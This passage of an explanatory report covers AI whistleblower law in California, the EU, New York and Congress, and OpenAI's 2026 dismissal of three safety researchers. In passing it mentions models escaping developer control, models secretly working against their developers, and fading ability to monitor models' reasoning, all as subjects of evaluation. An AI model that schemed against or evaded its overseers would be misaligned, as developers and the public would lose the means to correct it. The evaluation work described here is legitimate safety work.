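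That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct. They also believed that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight, as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's unusual board had lost a power struggle with Altman.

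### What the law covers in December 2026

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. The law prohibits employers from retaliating against someone who reports a suspected legal violation to a public authority or a superior, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. It does not address the problem that the 2024 letter described, because a dangerous act may be legal.

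SB 53, the California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap. It lets employees report that their company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only incidents of the kinds listed in the law count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

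This extra protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a testing team would qualify, but a product engineer who happened to find the same danger probably wouldn't. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still saw the law as a step forward, partly because companies must regularly remind covered staff of their rights.

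SB 53 also protects other employees indirectly. It requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so breaking a written commitment can now violate the law. The general whistleblower law then protects any employee who reports the violation to the authorities.

For example, suppose a company's framework promises to test every model for biological weapons risks before release, and a manager skips the test. A product engineer could report this to California's attorney general, and the company could not legally punish the engineer. But SB 53 allows the company to delete the test from its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If it had done so before the manager skipped the test, the engineer would have no violation to report. Someone on the testing team could still report the danger, but only if it was specific and serious enough.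 Deleting a commitment can therefore reduce what most staff may safely report.

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. It can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. As written, these rules are fairly favourable to employees, but employees have seldom won rulings under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has a similar burden of proof.

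SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk also excludes many safety disputes. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Even if her concerns were the reason, child safety would probably fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would need to rely on other laws.

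The EU's AI Act extended the 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, former workers and job applicants. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But they must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law. A researcher employed in San Francisco might also find it hard to use the directive against an American employer.

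New York moved in the opposite direction. Its original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, would have protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns. The state removed that section in March 2026, before the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Staff still have some protection under New York's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal acts and of substantial dangers to public health or safety.

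No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, including when they report that a company has failed to respond to a specific danger.

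The Great American AI Act, a separate draft from June 2026, would add federal whistleblower protections but block state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Depending on its final wording, employees could gain a federal right and lose parts of SB 53.

The table separates rights that a person can enforce from duties to maintain a reporting channel.

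| Provision | Who can use it | What they can report, and to whom | What it provides | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any employee | Suspected violations of law, to a public authority or a superior | A right to sue over retaliation | Individual right |
| SB 53, retaliation | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53, to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Court orders and legal fees | Individual right |
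| SB 53, internal process | The same employees, at developers with revenue above $500 million | The same matters, anonymously to the company | Monthly updates on the investigation | Duty to maintain a channel |
| EU directive, retaliation | Workers, former workers, contractors and some others | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or an authority, and sometimes to the public | Compensation and temporary relief under national law | Individual right |
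| EU directive, internal process | Workers at companies with at least 50 staff | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within about three months | Duty to maintain a channel |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | No whistleblower provisions | Neither |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations, to federal authorities or inside the company | Nothing unless Congress passes it | Individual right, if passed |

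### Anonymous channels and published policies

SB 53 requires a company to share the reports it receives through its internal channel, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them, the company need not share it with that person. Directors therefore have a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive choosing what to tell them, which could have helped the OpenAI board in 2023.

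The channel also stays open when the people who have used it leave. But the company investigates itself, and the law requires only a "reasonable" process. The fines of up to $1 million for breaking a safety framework do not apply if the company neglects the channel, so an employee may have to sue. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports to the state. These summaries may give outsiders a first idea of whether staff use the protections.

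SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 a coalition of whistleblowing groups and scholars asked companies to publish them, because five of the six it had examined kept theirs private. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after public criticism of its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute found that summer that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policy. By July 2026 its reviewers had been able to assess Meta's policy.

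A published policy lets a researcher compare protections before accepting a job, and lets outsiders notice if a company weakens them. It can also help current staff. One employee of a leading AI company told the campaign that they didn't know much about its whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. The campaign also asked for figures on how companies handle reports, which none of the major developers published at the time.

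### Protecting a post: Europe's data protection officers

Whistleblower laws protect people who make particular kinds of report. Protection attached to a role can also cover ordinary work, including unwelcome advice that never becomes a formal complaint. In the EU, for example, employers may not dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job, and the *Leistritz* ruling lets countries give them stronger protection.

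A later case, *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), limited this protection. X-FAB, a German chipmaker, had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that officers have a conflict of interest if another role lets them decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then upheld the removal. The law protects officers so that they can check the organisation independently, so an officer who would be checking their own decisions can lose the post.

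Regulators have fined companies for similar conflicts of interest. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 Berlin's regulator announced a €525,000 fine against a retail subsidiary whose data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it.

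If AI companies had an equivalent rule, OpenAI probably could not give the protected post to Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, because she would be judging models her own researchers built. A more junior safety official could qualify, but might need direct access to the board.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, examined how the role of data protection officer works in practice. Regulators in 25 countries and regions took part and received more than 17,000 replies. The board's January 2024 report was fairly encouraging about officers' skills and freedom from instructions. But it also found that some officers had too few resources, faced conflicts of interest or lacked regular access to top management, although the GDPR had required protection against all three problems since 2018. The replies came from organisations and their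 officers, so they may understate problems that either was reluctant to admit.

Protecting a role by law therefore seems to require a regulator that checks compliance. European regulators can demand documents and impose fines over an officer's working conditions, even if the officer never sues. No law gives a head of model testing at an American AI company comparable protection.

### Two accounts of the October 2026 dismissals

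OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that each of the three gave a different account of the reason they had heard for their dismissal.

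| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had needed access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

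Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the company really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety before its short-term interests.

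OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, and it said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Such details might help an attacker, so a company could have good reason to dismiss someone who shared them carelessly. But in their published letter, the three say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material (Associated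 Press, 2026).

All three had recently spoken out about the dangers of AI, which gives some support to their suspicion. But OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from them before. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls Korbak posting that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's tolerance had ended or the researchers had done something different.

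The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let safety staff talk openly with the wider field. They also asked for clear rules on what work with outside groups was allowed.

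The fired researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (top executives), according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, some of the letter's recipients may have known more about the disputed conversations than the public does. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, but that did not require it to reconsider the dismissals.

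### Could anyone have reviewed the decision?

The researchers' conversations with METR were probably unprotected. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private outsiders or the press. He thought it probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups either, and withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were justified (Nolan). An employee could have more protection for giving information to the state attorney general than for discussing it with an investigator the company had invited in.

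Bullock's point does not cover the concerns about monitoring that Korbak also raised internally at OpenAI. SB 53 protects reports to a superior, and a safety researcher could well be a covered employee. If he sued, he would have to show that he had reasonably believed there was a specific danger of catastrophe, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. A general concern that models are becoming harder to monitor might be too broad. If he showed both, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, and a court could examine evidence that the public has not seen.

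Under a rule like the one for data protection officers, Korbak could have challenged the dismissal without showing that he had reported a catastrophe. A court would have had to decide whether OpenAI dismissed him for doing his job, so much would have depended on his claim that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI could still have won by showing that he had shared information that his job did not require him to share.

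Inside the company, the board could have asked management to justify or reverse the decision, but the other bodies' power to do so is less clear. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its published powers don't cover dismissing individual staff, and the Safety Advisory Group only advises on models. OpenAI's statement on 9 October mentions an internal investigation, but not a review by any of these bodies. A simple rule could fill this gap by requiring the committee to hear from any safety researcher whom management wants to dismiss.

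California's attorney general has since given staff another reason to use the official route. When the state sued OpenAI in November, it invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The researchers had already been dismissed by then, and the state may have fewer specialists than METR who can interpret what an employee sends.

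A case against xAI could give an earlier indication of how California's courts treat AI safety warnings. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, alleging that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his safety findings. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing but Ba ignored his instructions. xAI did not immediately comment.

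SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, so he is relying on California's older, general whistleblower statute. That statute fits a warning about a broken law much better than a warning that a model is dangerous, which may be why his complaint describes safety failures as leading to illegal acts, including discrimination. The complaint also alleges that Ba tried to avoid a legally required EU audit by misrepresenting figures, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*.

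### What became of the promised assessors

On 12 September 2026, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The dismissed researchers feared that the company would use their case as an excuse to retreat from the promise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but the access it offered was much narrower than an employee's.

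Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of four evaluators' work with OpenAI. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to review alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

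These projects are useful, and some involve unreleased models that outsiders would not normally see. Apollo's agreement also partly protects its independence. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, none of the four groups is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments as a whole.

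The assessors also have limited contact with staff. If an employee approaches Apollo without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would make it hard for an employee to tell Apollo about a skipped test without management knowing. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have found such concerns themselves.

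Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could stop rumours being presented as findings, but it also gives management some control over what employees' warnings can achieve. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may at least disclose the refusal.

Korbak called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It has discussed a second, eight-week assessment with Transluce for early 2027, with broader access to models and information on how test results affect releases. But the first agreements are temporary, and Apollo's four-month agreement will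 end around March 2027 unless OpenAI extends it.
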